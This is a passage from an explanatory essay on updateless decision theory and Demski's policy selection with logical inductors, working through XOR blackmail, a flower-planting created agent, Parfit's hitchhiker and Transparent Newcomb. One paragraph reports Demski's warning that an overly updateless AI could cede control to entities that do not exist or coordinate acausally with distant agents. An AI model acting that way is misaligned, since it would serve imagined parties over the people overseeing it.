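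Traders can correct this if the list grows slowly enough. Suppose the winning policy is regularly overrated by some amount δ. Because trades must vary continuously with prices, a trader may be unable to tell exactly which policy will win. It can still find all the policies whose estimates are within some ε < δ of the highest, and bet that all of them are overrated. The list must grow slowly enough that the trader has time to do this at stage m. Demski thinks a suitable rate very probably exists, but does not work it out.

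### Exploring whole policies

The estimates in step 2 can be wrong for policies the agent never adopts, as LIDT's estimate was for the $10 it passed over. Demski again uses exploration, but now the agent picks a whole policy at random from the list on a small fraction of problems.

His earlier post *Predictable Exploration* explains why ordinary exploration is a poor guide when others predict the agent's actions. An agent that occasionally takes a random action learns what happens when it takes that action unexpectedly, but in problems with a predictor it needs to know what happens when it takes the action reliably. If the agent can predict its own exploration, however, it knows in advance which option it will take, and its estimates for the others may be undefined or worthless.

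Using two stages solves this. The exploration only has to look random at stage m, when the agent chooses its policy. Anyone who can run the inductor past that stage can see what the agent will do.

A sentence that refers to its own price, such as "P_m prices this sentence below ε", provides this kind of randomness. Traders would buy it if its price were regularly too low and sell it if its price were regularly too high. The price therefore settles near ε, and the sentence is true about that fraction of the time, with no pattern that traders at stage m can exploit. The agent explores whenever the sentence is true.

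Demski has the agent explore policies because random actions teach it too little about games. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, an agent that predictably cooperates invites the other player to defect, so it would learn not to cooperate. A policy he calls NicerBot cooperates with a probability slightly higher than its estimate of the other player's probability of cooperating. This gives the other player a reason to cooperate, which the agent can discover only by trying the whole policy. Demski concedes that LIDT would still defect against NicerBot, and that a shrewder opponent might hold out for an even more generous policy.

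Suppose the agent has faced XOR blackmail 10,000 times with a policy of paying and 10,000 times with a policy of refusing, and termites turned up in exactly 1% of each set. With the paying policy, it received 9,900 letters and paid $9.9 million. It also lost $100 million to termites on the 100 occasions when no letter came. With the refusing policy, it received 100 letters and lost $100 million to termites.

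An agent that looks only at the cases where a letter came sees 9,900 payments followed by a sound house and 100 refusals followed by termites, so refusing looks a thousand times worse than paying. Those cases leave out the 100 infestations that occurred without a letter under the paying policy. An agent that compares policies counts these infestations too, and finds that paying cost $109.9 million in total and refusing cost $100 million.

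As in the mugging, exploring more actions would not change the updateful agent's decision. If the predictor can also foresee the exploration, the agent pays only after letters that were sent because the house was sound.

Demski concludes that policy selection converges to refusing. Convergence can be slow, because the choice requires accurate beliefs at an early stage and the two policies differ by only $990 when $1,000,000 is at stake. If P_m put the chance of termites at 1% under the paying policy and 1.1% under the refusing one, the agent would pay. Demski calls policy selection "just a dirty trick" because its results depend on f and the method gives no guidance on choosing f.

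### A simulated agent with the letter planted in it

Before deciding whether to send the letter, the predictor needs to know how the agent would respond to it. If he never sends it, he can't learn this from the agent's actual behaviour. Demski therefore adds a second, simulated agent, A′(n), whose deductive state contains the letter whether or not the predictor sends it.

The early stage picks a policy σ_n, which A′(n) shares with the real agent. The predictor runs σ_n on a version of the later market that has "the letter came" in its deductive state, and sees whether A′(n) pays. He also checks for termites, and sends the real letter if exactly one of "A′(n) pays" and "there are termites" is true. The report of the letter then enters D_n, and the real agent runs σ_n on P_n. If nothing else distinguishes the two deductive states, the real agent does what A′(n) did.

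A deductive state can therefore contain a false sentence. If the agent's policy is to refuse and there are no termites, the settled facts of A′(n) include "the letter came" even though nobody sent a letter. With a refusing policy, this happens 99% of the time. For every real agent that reads the letter, about a hundred simulated ones do. Soares and Fallenstein describe policy selection similarly, as the agent acting as if it can't tell whether it is really making the observation or is only part of someone's prediction.

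A planted sentence could contradict the rest of the deductive state if the agent can prove that an agent with its policy never receives the letter. This risk is greater in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem. In XOR blackmail, the letter can arrive under either policy. An agent that refuses to pay receives it if the house has termites, and an agent that pays receives it if the house has none. An agent that knows its own policy but not whether its house has termites can therefore accept that it received the letter without contradiction.

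The best policy in XOR blackmail is to ignore the letter, so an agent that couldn't read its mail would do just as well. But nobody could pose the problem to such an agent, because the predictor's condition refers to what the agent would do on receiving the letter. An agent may also get other letters that it should answer, and policy selection lets it read all of them before it acts.

### Which stage contains the letter

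Policy selection refuses to pay because the letter is missing from P_m, which the agent uses to rank the policies. If the letter were already in D_m when the agent compared policies, adopting the paying policy would mean that there are no termites, and adopting the refusing policy would mean that there are. The agent would then estimate −$1,000 for paying and −$1,000,000 for refusing, and would pick the paying policy. It would still be choosing among complete policies, but its choice would be updateful because the state from which it evaluated them would contain the observation.

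MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, make the same point about decision theories in general. They draw causal graphs with one node for the agent's decision and another for its *decision rule*, or policy. To act as it would have wanted to commit itself to act, an agent has to choose the rule rather than the decision and stop conditioning on its observation. They prefer "updatelessness" to "policy selection" because choosing a policy while still conditioning on the observation isn't enough.

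The table compares four agents that have read the letter. The causal agent in the second row gives termites a probability of 1%, which is correct if it had no idea beforehand whether it would pay.

| What the agent compares | Is the letter in the state it evaluates from? | Pay | Refuse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, by conditioning on them | yes | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | pay |
| Actions, by their causal effects | yes | −$11,000 | −$10,000 | refuse |
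| Policies, by conditioning on them | yes | −$1,000 | −$1,000,000 | pay |
| Policies, by conditioning on them | no | −$10,990 | −$10,000 | refuse |

Taking the letter out of the evaluation without switching to policies doesn't work either, because the agent's action is still evidence about the letter. Suppose an agent conditions on "I pay" and "I don't pay" without assuming that the letter came. It only ever pays in response to the letter, so "I pay" implies that the letter came and that there are no termites, for a loss of $1,000. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to have either policy, "I don't pay" goes with about a 2% chance of termites, for an expected loss of about $19,800, so it pays.

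MacDermott and colleagues add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which an agent that conditions on its observation would act differently if it selected a policy instead of an action. For causal theories, XOR blackmail seems to be such a problem. The causal agent in the second row refuses because it imagines changing only its action, after the predictor has made his prediction. If it imagined changing its policy, which the predictor has studied, the prediction would change too. Given the letter, a prediction that the agent pays would mean there are no termites, so the agent would pay.

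The formulas in *Functional Decision Theory* also give the observation two possible places. Evidential and causal agents condition on their observation x and then compare actions. A functional agent instead includes x in what it varies, asking what would follow if its procedure, *given x as input*, returned one action or another. Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the objection that such an agent ignores evidence by saying that a different observation would have led it to consider a different output of the procedure. In Demski's model, P_n corresponds to that input. If the letter is in P_n but not in P_m, the agent can respond to it and still choose its policy updatelessly.

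An agent can therefore be updateful about some things and updateless about others. D_m may include the rumour, the usual frequency of termites, the predictor's honesty and the letters from earlier problems, and the agent uses all of this when it ranks its policies. In a comment, Demski calls policy selection "mostly updateless" for this reason, with f determining how much the agent has learned by the time it chooses. The letter does no harm only if the report of it enters the deductive state after stage f(n) and no later than stage n.

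## Planting flowers: an agent that can infer it exists

The letter in XOR blackmail arrives at a definite time, so an agent can rank its policies beforehand. Other facts may be available to the agent from the start. For example, an agent can infer that it exists if it has a working camera, or a few axioms about itself in its deductive state. In one of the problems in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, that inference alone leads the agent to choose a bad policy.

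A creator wants an agent that will plant flowers. She writes a program, gives it an arbitrary utility function, and studies the code closely. She runs the program only if she can predict that it will plant flowers. The agent would lose some utility by planting them, but less than it would lose by never having existed. Should the agent plant the flowers?

Suppose existing without planting is worth 100 to the agent, planting costs 10, and never existing is worth 0. Suppose also that the creator misjudges 1% of programs, whichever way they would act. (If she never erred, "I exist" and "I refuse to plant" could not both be true, and the expected utility of refusing, given existence, would be undefined.)

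She runs a program with a planting policy 99% of the time, so that policy is worth 0.99 × 90 = 89.1. She runs a refusing program only by mistake, so refusing is worth 0.01 × 100 = 1. But if the agent takes its own existence as given before comparing the policies, planting is worth 90 and refusing is worth 100.

| What the agent knows when it ranks policies | Chance that it exists, if it refuses | Plant | Refuse | Choice |
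|---|---|---|---|---|
| The creator's rule, but not whether she ran the program | 1% | 89.1 | 1 | plant |
| The creator's rule, and that the program is running | near 100% | 90 | 100 | refuse |

### How "I exist" gets into the deductive state

So far the whole problem, including the creator, has been part of the definition of the agent's utility. Demski points out that nothing in this setup implies that the agent exists, so the early stage P_m must also evaluate worlds where it doesn't. Policy selection solves this version as long as the creator's decision is still unknown at stage m. But he adds that it might seem very reasonable to give the deductive state axioms about the agent itself, or its sense data. Elsewhere in the post he says that sensory observations probably should go into the inductor's state.

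Some self-knowledge is harmless, such as knowing that "Program A returns 'plant' on this input." This is a statement about a mathematical function, and its truth doesn't depend on whether anyone runs A. The creator relies on such statements when she reads the code, and the agent needs them to work out what would follow from a policy. But "Program A is running" is a claim about the world, and it reveals the creator's decision.

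The agent A can also infer from sense data that it exists. Suppose D_m contains "A's camera showed bare soil at noon" and "A's camera records only while A is running". Every truth assignment consistent with these two sentences makes "A is running" true, even if D_m doesn't contain that sentence. Policy selection then fails as follows.

1. The price of "A never ran" at stage m is close to 0, like the price of heads in the mugging once "tails" was established.
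2. The estimate for refusing rises from 1 to nearly 100, because the cases in which refusal left the program on the shelf have dropped out of the average. The estimate for planting only rises from 89.1 to 90.
3. Planting now looks like a pure cost of 10, and the agent adopts the refusing policy.
4. The creator, who can follow all this in the code, almost never runs the program.

The second step depends on r, the probability that A never ran *given* that its policy is to refuse. Refusing is worth 100(1 − r), so the agent prefers refusing to planting once r falls below about 10%. Since r is a ratio of two probabilities, the probability of "A never ran" has to become small relative to that of "A has the refusing policy", not just small in absolute terms.

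Leaving out the sentence that connects the camera to the program may not help. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a reasoner can check whether a finite set of truth values is propositionally consistent with D_m, but not much more. The connection might need a long proof that hasn't reached D_m yet. But logical inductors can do what *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) calls outpacing deduction. If the agent's existence follows from its sense data in a pattern the market has already learned, the price of the sentence saying that the agent exists can be near 1 before the proof reaches D_m.

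A smaller f(n) doesn't necessarily help either. Axioms about the agent may already be in D_1, so there is no earlier stage without them. The designer then has to withhold them until after stage m. Demski says whether this is feasible depends on how one states the problem.

One could also write the reports as conditionals, such as "if A is running, its camera shows bare soil". Worlds in which nobody runs A satisfy that sentence automatically, so the market can keep giving them substantial probability. But the report then gives no information about the soil in those worlds, and the early stage may need that information to estimate what planting costs.

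### What never existing is worth

The 0 for never existing was an assumption, and an updateful agent has no use for it. Such an agent compares 90 with 100 whatever number stands there. An updateless agent can't rank its policies without one. If v is the value of never existing, then

plant: 0.99 × 90 + 0.01v
refuse: 0.01 × 100 + 0.99v

and planting is better only if v is below about 89.9.

A utility function written without this problem in mind may give the wrong v, or none. Suppose it only counts the agent's effort, with 0 for doing nothing and −10 for planting. A world without the agent contains no effort, so its natural score is 0. Planting is worth −9.9 on average and refusing is worth 0, so the agent refuses even though it ranked its policies without knowing that it exists. To match Demski's description, never existing would have to score below about −10. A default of zero isn't neutral,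 because adding a constant only to the worlds that contain the agent can change this decision, whereas adding it to every outcome changes no decisions.

The utility function doesn't need a term for the agent's own existence. An agent that cares only about the number of trees in the world can value a world without itself by counting the trees there. If another gardener would have planted just as many, the agent values both worlds equally and has no reason to plant flowers to make sure it exists.

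*You're in Newcomb's Box* (2011), by the LessWrong user honoredb, contains an earlier problem of the same kind. Omega offers you two boxes with $100 in each, and you may take both or only Box B. Before you choose, Omega explains that a god called Prometheus made you. Prometheus looked through blueprints for human embryos and created only those he guessed would grow into people who take just Box B. His foresight was very good but not perfect.

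The post mentions people who would hate to cease existing but wouldn't mind never having existed. They can take both boxes under either rule, since for them v is no lower than the value of the life they have. Its author suspects that most people, like him, "score the universe higher" for having themselves in it. For them, taking both boxes risks far more than the extra $100 is worth, if they choose their policy before taking their existence as given.

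### Parfit's hitchhiker

A better-known problem, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, has the same payoffs but an agent that exists throughout. In the version in the post *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, you are dying in a desert when a driver who can tell whether you are lying stops beside you. He'll take you to town if it is in his interest, and asks whether you will give him $100 from a cash machine when you get there. You realise that once in town you will have no reason to pay. You say yes anyway, and he tells you that you are lying and drives away.

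Arbital's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* sets the price at $1,000 and, for comparison with other problems, values your life at $1,000,000. If the driver is right 99% of the time, a policy of paying is worth 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and a policy of refusing is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. Once you are in town, paying is worth $999,000 and refusing is worth $1,000,000.

According to Arbital, causal and evidential agents both die in the desert. The causal agent knows that once it is in the city, it will reason that nothing it does can put it back in the desert. The evidential agent knows that it will already be able to see the city, so paying won't be further good news about having got there. In XOR blackmail, by contrast, paying was good news because the letter left open whether the house had termites.

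Policy selection handles the hitchhiker more easily than the flower-planter. In the desert, the agent can know that it exists, that it is thirsty and that a driver is talking to it, and still choose to pay. Only "I am in town" has to stay out of D_m. The hitchhiker can also protect itself without being updateless, since in the desert even an LIDT agent would sign a contract that fined it heavily for not paying, as it would if it could foresee a mugging.

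The flower-planter never has that opportunity. It doesn't exist before the creator decides, and signing afterwards would gain it nothing, so the argument from reflective stability has little force here. A commenter on *You're in Newcomb's Box* similarly argued that ordinary decision theory can give you a reason to switch to an updateless rule if you consider such a problem beforehand, but that it seems too late to switch if you just find yourself in one.

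A functional agent chooses correctly even after it has been rescued or created. If its procedure returned "refuse", the driver would have left it in the desert, or the creator would have left it unrun, so it pays the driver or plants the flowers even though it can see that neither happened. This reasoning requires a map of how changing the output of a mathematical function would change everything else. *Functional Decision Theory* takes that map as given and describes how to construct one as perhaps the largest open problem in the theory. Demski does without the map because he thinks conditioning is all an agent will ever have. He gets a similar effect by conditioning from an early state, which has to be one in which the agent doesn't yet know that it exists.

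### Worlds the agent knows to be unreal

The objection to planting flowers is that the agent gives up 10 for the sake of outcomes in worlds that it knows didn't happen. The program is already running, and the creator can't go back and not run it.

Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* makes this objection using the case of a blackmail victim who could avoid ruin by paying $1. Functional decision theory says to refuse, because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. Schwarz replies that not being blackmailed "isn't on the table", since the victim already is. Never having existed is even less of an option for an agent that is deciding whether to plant.

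Schwarz also describes a case about existence, called Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would much rather exist miserably than not at all. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If that theory recommended childlessness, the man probably wouldn't exist, so it recommends having children. Schwarz points out that agents who follow causal decision theory have much better lives in this position.

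That is a fair hit, but I don't think it carries over to the flowers.

The father's decision depended on his own theory, so a son who follows causal decision theory still exists and is better off. The flower creator reads the agent's own code, so unless she makes a mistake, a program that refuses to plant flowers can't owe its existence to someone else's planting.

Aris Katsaris, commenting on *You're in Newcomb's Box*, proposed a harsher version in which Prometheus creates only people who he believes would choose horrible self-mutilation over a million dollars. Katsaris would take the million. If Prometheus is right 99.99% of the time, there will be about ten thousand self-mutilators for every person like Katsaris, but Katsaris already knows which kind he is. An updateless agent also takes the million if the mutilated life is worse than never existing. But if that life is worth even 1, on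 a scale where never existing is 0 and the rich life is 100, the policy of mutilation averages about 1 and the policy of taking the money averages 0.01. The updateless rule then recommends mutilation, which many people will find hard to accept.

The best reply to "I exist, so planting gains me nothing" is that the creator reads this reasoning in the code before deciding whether to run it. When she sees that it leads the program not to plant, she usually won't run it, and the premise "I exist" will be false. This explains why nobody who wanted a program to get run would write that reasoning into it, but it gives a program that already knows it is running no new reason to plant. Schwarz says of the blackmail case that neither side can prove its judgement right from neutral premises, and the same seems true here. He also suggests another way to build agents that behave well in such cases, which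 is to change what they care about. A creator who could choose the utility function could make the program like planting flowers, and then even a causal agent would plant them.

An updateless agent can also go wrong by taking too many possible creators seriously. *You're in Newcomb's Box* goes on to argue that evolution made us much as Prometheus did, so anyone who takes only Box B should also try to have as many descendants as possible. The author asks readers to refute this, and several commenters tried. Their best answer is that evolution doesn't predict what anyone will do. It selects on what your ancestors did, so your decision not to have children doesn't make it any less likely that they had you.

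In a comment on his own post, Demski gives Richard Ngo a general form of this worry. He warns that an AI that is too updateless can give up control to "entities which we don't think of as existing", while one that is too updateful can miss chances to coordinate with agents elsewhere in the multiverse that reason as it does. The flower-planter can fail in both ways. If it knows too much when it ranks its policies, it refuses to plant flowers and the creator doesn't run it.

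The agent can know too little if it ranks its policies before it learns who is reading its code. Suppose it gives a 40% chance to the creator who wants flowers and 60% to another, who doesn't actually exist, who runs only programs that won't plant them. Planting is then worth about 36 and refusing about 60, so the agent refuses and the real creator doesn't run it. It would plant only if it gave the real creator a probability above about 53%.

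Commenters on *Who's afraid of acausal trades* (2026), a post about bargains between parties that can't communicate, raise the same difficulty about rival partners that No-mega poses for the mugging. The flower-planter can dismiss the rivals only if its early deductive state identifies which creator is reading the code. That state must still leave out what the creator decided, which is awkward for an agent that learns who made it by looking around.

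## Transparent Newcomb: an observation that the agent's policy rules out

In the flower problem, the creator misjudged 1% of programs, so "I exist" and "I refuse to plant" could both be true. The predictor in Transparent Newcomb never errs, so an agent with a good policy can be asked about an observation that its policy makes impossible.

Omega sets out two transparent boxes. The small one always holds $1,000, and the large one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the large one. Omega first works out what the agent would do if it saw the large box empty, and puts in the million if and only if the agent would still take only the large box.

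A policy specifies what the agent does if it sees the large box full and what it does if it sees the box empty, so there are four policies. The third column of the table gives the result of each policy under the rule just stated. The last column gives the result if Omega instead asks what the agent would do on seeing the large box *full*.

| Small box, if the large one is full | Small box, if the large one is empty | Omega asks about an empty box | Omega asks about a full box |
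|---|---|---|---|
| leave | leave | sees full, gets $1,000,000 | sees full, gets $1,000,000 |
| take | leave | sees full, gets $1,001,000 | sees empty, gets $0 |
| leave | take | sees empty, gets $1,000 | sees full, gets $1,000,000 |
| take | take | sees empty, gets $1,000 | sees empty, gets $1,000 |

An updateful agent takes the small box whatever it sees, because the contents of the large box are already fixed and taking the small one adds $1,000. This puts it in the bottom row, with $1,000 under either rule. When Omega asks about an empty box, the best policy is to leave the small box if the large one is empty and take both if it is full. An agent with that policy never sees the large box empty, so it never has to give up the $1,000. When Omega asks about a full box, the same policy is the worst of the four, and the two policies that leave the small box when the large one is full tie for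 best.

These results don't need a perfect predictor. If Omega predicts what the agent would do on seeing the large box empty, and is right 99% of the time, the best policy averages $990,990 and always taking both boxes averages $11,000. Under the other rule, a 1% error rate breaks the tie, because taking the small box when the large one is empty then adds $10 to the average.

In a later essay, *Coherent Care*, Demski lists more variants and remarks that the differences hardly matter on most theories. That is true of updateful theories, but an updateless agent has to know which question Omega asks. If Omega averages the two answers, it fills the large box half the time for an agent that would leave the small box in only one case. Both mixed policies then have an expected payoff of $500,500, and the best policy is to always leave the small box, which pays $1,000,000.

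### When "empty" joins the deductive state

The following is a derivation from the definitions in the logical induction paper, which doesn't discuss this problem. Suppose the agent's deductive state contains, or implies, two sentences:

1. The large box is full if and only if the agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one empty.
2. The agent would leave the small box on seeing the large one empty.

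The agent could derive sentence 2 from its own source code. Demski and Garrabrant stress that an agent embedded in its environment has to reason about itself as one more physical system. The two sentences together imply that the large box is full. Adding "the large box is empty" therefore leaves no assignment of true and false that satisfies every sentence in the state.

The first case is an agent that searches for proofs about what each action would earn and takes the action with the best proven result. From "the large box is full", it can derive "the large box is full, or taking both boxes pays $5 million". Combining this with "the large box is empty", it can derive that taking both boxes pays $5 million. The same two steps can prove any other sentence, including that taking both boxes pays nothing. The agent's action therefore depends on which proof its search reaches first.

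An inconsistent D_n also voids a logical inductor's guarantees, though less obviously. A trader exploits a market only if the possible values of its holdings have no upper bound. Once D_n is inconsistent, no truth assignment fits it, so later days add no possible values. The earlier days contribute only finitely many, so the values are bounded and no trader exploits the market, whatever its prices are. Every market then meets the definition of a logical inductor, including one that prices "1 + 1 = 2" at zero forever, so the definition no longer constrains the agent's beliefs.

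The contradiction may not appear immediately. Suppose D_n contains Omega's rule and "the large box is empty", but the proof of sentence 2 hasn't arrived yet. The agent takes the small box in every remaining assignment, so the market's probability that it will do so is pushed towards 1. This is correct if the agent would take the box, and no contradiction ever appears. But if the agent would leave it, the market comes to assign a high probability to something false, and once the proof arrives, no consistent assignment remains.

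With a perfect Omega, a real agent that would leave the small box never sees an empty large one. The problem arises if Omega simulates the agent by running a copy with "the large box is empty" written into its deductive state. The blackmailer did the same thing when it told simulated agents about a letter that nobody had sent. Those agents could explain the letter by supposing that they had termites, but this one knows Omega's rule and its own policy, so no unknown fact could explain the empty box.

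There is also a circularity, because Omega fills the box according to what the copy does. If the contradiction led the copy to take the small box, sentence 2 would be false, and a deductive process that delivers only true statements about programs could not have delivered it. Sentence 2 can therefore be in the deductive state only if the agent leaves the small box even when its premises contradict each other, and the theory of logical inductors does not guarantee that it will.

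### "Empty" as an input

An updateless agent can avoid this by using "empty" only as the input to its policy. It has already settled that σ(empty) = leave. Anyone can look up that value without accepting that the box is empty, just as anyone can work out f(3) without accepting that x is 3. Omega can look up σ(empty), get "leave" and fill the box, and sentences 1 and 2 stay consistent.

In Demski's policy selection, however, policies take the observation from prices in the later market P_n, so D_n has to include the report of the observation. For example, a policy might be "leave the small box if the price of 'the large box is empty' is above 90 cents". If D_n is inconsistent, it no longer constrains that price. The price may then not reflect what the agent observed, and choosing the policy early doesn't fix this.

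One repair is to give the policy its observation through a separate channel instead of as an established sentence. Another is to record something weaker, such as "my camera reports an empty box", which can be true inside a simulation while the real box is full. This fails if the state also includes the claim that the camera is never wrong. A third is to let Omega make occasional mistakes. An agent that would leave the small box can then see the large box empty and conclude that Omega made a mistake.

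This last repair removes the contradiction but not the disagreement about what to do. If Omega mistakenly leaves the large box empty, the agent can get $1,000 by taking both boxes, but its policy is to take only the empty box and get nothing.

### Are these two different questions?

Perhaps both sides are right, since taking the small box is the best *act* for someone who sees that the large box is empty, while the best *policy* includes leaving the small box. Demski attributes this view to Daniel Herrmann, based on conversations, and sees similar views in the work of Cole Wyeth and the philosopher William MacAskill.

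The attribution fits Wyeth well. His *What Makes a Theory of Intelligence Useful?* distinguishes *action theory*, about the best action, from *policy theory*, about the best policy when the environment may read it directly. He counts functional decision theory as a policy theory and is fairly convinced that it is correct within its domain. But he thinks it beats causal decision theory on very few problems once agents are messier than simple programs that can be copied perfectly.

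In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) is less conciliatory. He does say that functional theory is "not playing the same game" as causal and evidential theory, because they assess acts directly and it seems to assess decision procedures. He proposes assessing everything by the same standard, which he calls *Global CDT*. Defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma can then be the right act even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. But he thinks functional theory is wrong about acts. Under his principle of *Guaranteed Payoffs*, an agent with no uncertainty about its situation or its payoffs should take whatever pays most, so an agent who sees that the large box is empty should take the $1,000.

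MacAskill's example, *Bomb*, has higher stakes. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion times has put a bomb in the left box if she expected you to choose the right box. Taking the right box costs $100. You can see the bomb, but under functional decision theory, you should still take the left box and burn to death. A policy of going left carries a 10⁻²⁴ chance of death, while a policy of going right costs almost exactly $100. Going left is the better policy unless dying that way is worse than losing $10²⁶. MacAskill expects readers to find this recommendation absurd, and many do.

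A 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, keeps the recommendation but drops the claim that following it is rational. It uses decision theory to determine which choices are rational, and a separate "commitment theory" to determine which choices an agent should bind itself to in advance. The post criticises Global CDT for failing on counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin. Once the agent knows that the coin fell tails, heads was never possible, so Global CDT ignores what a disposition to pay would have earned after heads.

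Transparent Newcomb raises a similar difficulty for Global CDT. Before Omega makes its prediction, acquiring a disposition to leave the small box causes the large box to be full. Once the agent has seen that the large box is empty, acquiring that disposition only costs it $1,000. Assessing policies as well as acts therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, because the assessment of a policy still depends on what the agent knows at the time.

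Elias Schmied, who is on the updateless side, does not want the truce either. When a reader compared the dispute to the one between act and rule utilitarianism, he replied that proponents of functional and updateless decision theory make a stranger claim, that the act which looks irrational locally is the correct one. He thinks they are right but explain it badly.

### A decision problem as a function

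Demski rejects the truce too, arguing that it relies on too thin an idea of a decision problem. In *Coherent Care*, a *decision-point* is a description of the agent's beliefs and available actions, such as "The large box is empty, and you may take or leave the small one." A *decision procedure* is a function from decision-points to actions. A *decision problem* is a function that takes a whole decision procedure and returns a world and a utility, possibly at random. It can call the procedure on several decision-points but has no access to the procedure's source code.

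Transparent Newcomb can be written out as a function of this kind:

1. Call the procedure on "the large box is empty".
2. Fill the large box if the answer is "leave", and otherwise leave it empty.
3. Call the procedure on what the large box now shows.
4. Pay out according to that answer.

Any decision procedure can go through these steps, and the table above gives the results. Demski had similarly said, in a 2019 comment on MacAskill's critique, that nobody should state a decision problem without a definite way of putting agents into it.

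He contrasts this with the *Smoking Lesion*. Smoking is strongly correlated with lung cancer, but only because a genetic lesion tends to cause both. You would enjoy smoking whether or not you had cancer. Under causal theory, you should smoke. But someone who knowingly follows causal theory smokes with or without the lesion, so the correlation found in the general population doesn't hold for people like them. The problem therefore can't include such an agent if its statistics are supposed to apply to them.

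One commenter on the essay had the opposite intuition. The Smoking Lesion seemed fairly well defined to him, because a partial correlation leaves room to resist the urge. Transparent Newcomb seemed to "throw a type error", because if Omega is perfect and honest, an agent looking at a full box can't take both, so taking both shouldn't be on the list of actions. Another commenter complained that the essay has Omega ask about a full box but then discusses an agent looking at an empty one. Such an agent should obviously take the small box, as the last column of the table shows.

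The "type error" is a fair objection to a problem given as a single decision-point plus the statement that Omega is never wrong, but the mismatch is easily fixed. The objection has less force against the four steps, where Omega's accuracy results from the procedure and is not an extra premise. Under either rule, the procedure determines what an agent sees if it would take both boxes when the large one is full. If Omega asks what the agent would do on seeing a full box, this agent sees an empty one.

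The problem is ill-formed if Omega has to predict what the agent will *actually* do after seeing whatever Omega put in the large box. A commenter in another discussion imagined someone who takes both boxes if the large one is full and leaves the small one if it is empty, to spite the predictor. Omega then predicts wrongly whether or not it fills the box. With an agent that does the reverse, either prediction would be correct, and the agent would get $1,000,000 if Omega fills the box and $1,000 if it doesn't. Neither policy has a definite payoff until someone specifies which hypothetical Omega considers, which is why the rule at the start of this section mentions only one.

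### Two kinds of calibration

It seems unfair to give an agent false beliefs about its situation and then blame it for choosing badly. Demski therefore wants decision problems to be *calibrated*, meaning that the beliefs in each decision-point match what happens when the agent's decision procedure goes through the problem. In both of his definitions of calibration, the procedure receives an input at each call and keeps no memory of earlier calls. Q denotes the probabilities in the agent's subjective state, and P denotes the true probabilities given the procedure.

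**Observation calibration** ties each call to an observation o. For every claim x, it requires

Q(x) = P(x | o), whenever P(o) > 0.

**Subjective-state calibration** treats the whole subjective state s as what the agent observes. It requires

Q(x) = P(x | a call with state s occurs in the run).

Suppose Omega asks about an empty large box, and the agent's procedure leaves the small box in that case. The problem satisfies observation calibration, because the event "the large box is empty" has probability zero and so puts no constraint on the state Omega uses in step 1. It fails subjective-state calibration, which depends on how often the state "the large box is certainly empty" occurs. That state occurs at step 1 of every run and gives probability 1 to the box being empty, but the box is full in every run.

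Demski's fix is to have Omega query a state that records only that the box *appears* to be empty. The agent must then have accurate beliefs about how often a box that appears empty really is empty. Omega may imagine an agent only if that agent knows it might be imaginary.

This is why he considers subjective-state calibration the more updateful idea. It excludes predictors that imagine an agent seeing something false and believing it, and many of the problems that motivate updateless theories rely on such predictors. It also gives the agent the information it needs to choose well by ordinary updating. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study this idea for causal decision theory, starting from the original Newcomb's problem, where the large box is opaque. An agent that thinks it may be inside the predictor's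 simulation can have a causal reason to leave the small box, because leaving it in the simulation causes the predictor to fill the large one.

The same reasoning works in Transparent Newcomb. Suppose the agent sees an apparently empty large box, and let q be its probability that it is in the simulation. If it is, leaving the small box causes the real large box to be full, which gains the real agent about $1,000,000. If it isn't, leaving the small box loses $1,000. So a causal agent that cares about the real agent's winnings leaves the small box whenever q is above roughly 0.1%. An agent that would take the small box sees an apparently empty large box twice, once in the simulation and once in reality, so q is one half if the two occasions count equally. An agent that would leave the small box sees this only in the simulation, so q is 1. Both values of q favour leaving the small box.

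When the large box looks full, the causal agent knows that it isn't in the simulation, because Omega only simulates the empty case. It takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. This updateful agent matches the best policy in the table, but only because it has a correct theory of how likely it is to be simulated. "Each call counts equally" is a position in *anthropics*, the study of how to reason about which of several observers one is, and Demski dislikes building such a position into a definition. Under this approach, the agent's calibrated beliefs could also change if Omega simulated it a few more times and ignored the answers. Under observation calibration, those extra calls make no difference as long as they are calibrated themselves.

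Demski thinks observation calibration is probably more general than subjective-state calibration. A technique called *superconditioning* represents almost any change of belief as a Bayesian update in a larger space of possibilities, so problems with subjective-state calibration can nearly always be recast as problems with observation calibration. The reverse seems to require real limits on what predictors can do. Demski could still be persuaded that the two conditions are equally expressive.

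Observation calibration creates a problem for evidential theory, because an agent with accurate beliefs gives probability zero to actions it won't take and so can't condition on them. Demski's preferred solution is a "trembling hand", much like the exploration added to LIDT. One could also exempt the agent's beliefs about its own actions from the calibration requirement.

### What the argument needs

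The updateless answer to Transparent Newcomb is better if one accepts observation calibration and judges decision procedures by their average results on a problem. Someone who evaluates acts rather than decision procedures can reject the second condition. Schwarz grants that with transparent boxes, nearly everyone who takes one box gets a million and most of those who take both get $1,000. He still thinks that taking both is rational, because it leaves you $1,000 better off whatever is in the large box. He also doesn't accept that one-boxers do better in general. In a separate piece, he asks why their disposition should matter only in Newcomb problems, and offers a counterexample he calls "Newcomb's Revenge". MacAskill makes a similar point by imagining a world where functional decision theorists are burned at the stake.

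David Lewis, a leading defender of causal theory, would also have questioned the demand for calibration. In a passage Demski quotes, Lewis says it is reasonable to ask what someone who doesn't fully know their own mind should do. Demski replies that Lewis is thinking about giving advice, whereas someone designing an agent wouldn't build in a flaw on purpose. When a problem can't be calibrated for a procedure, Demski usually counts this in the procedure's favour, because it means the procedure never gets into that situation. But he allows that some failures of calibration reflect badly on the procedure.

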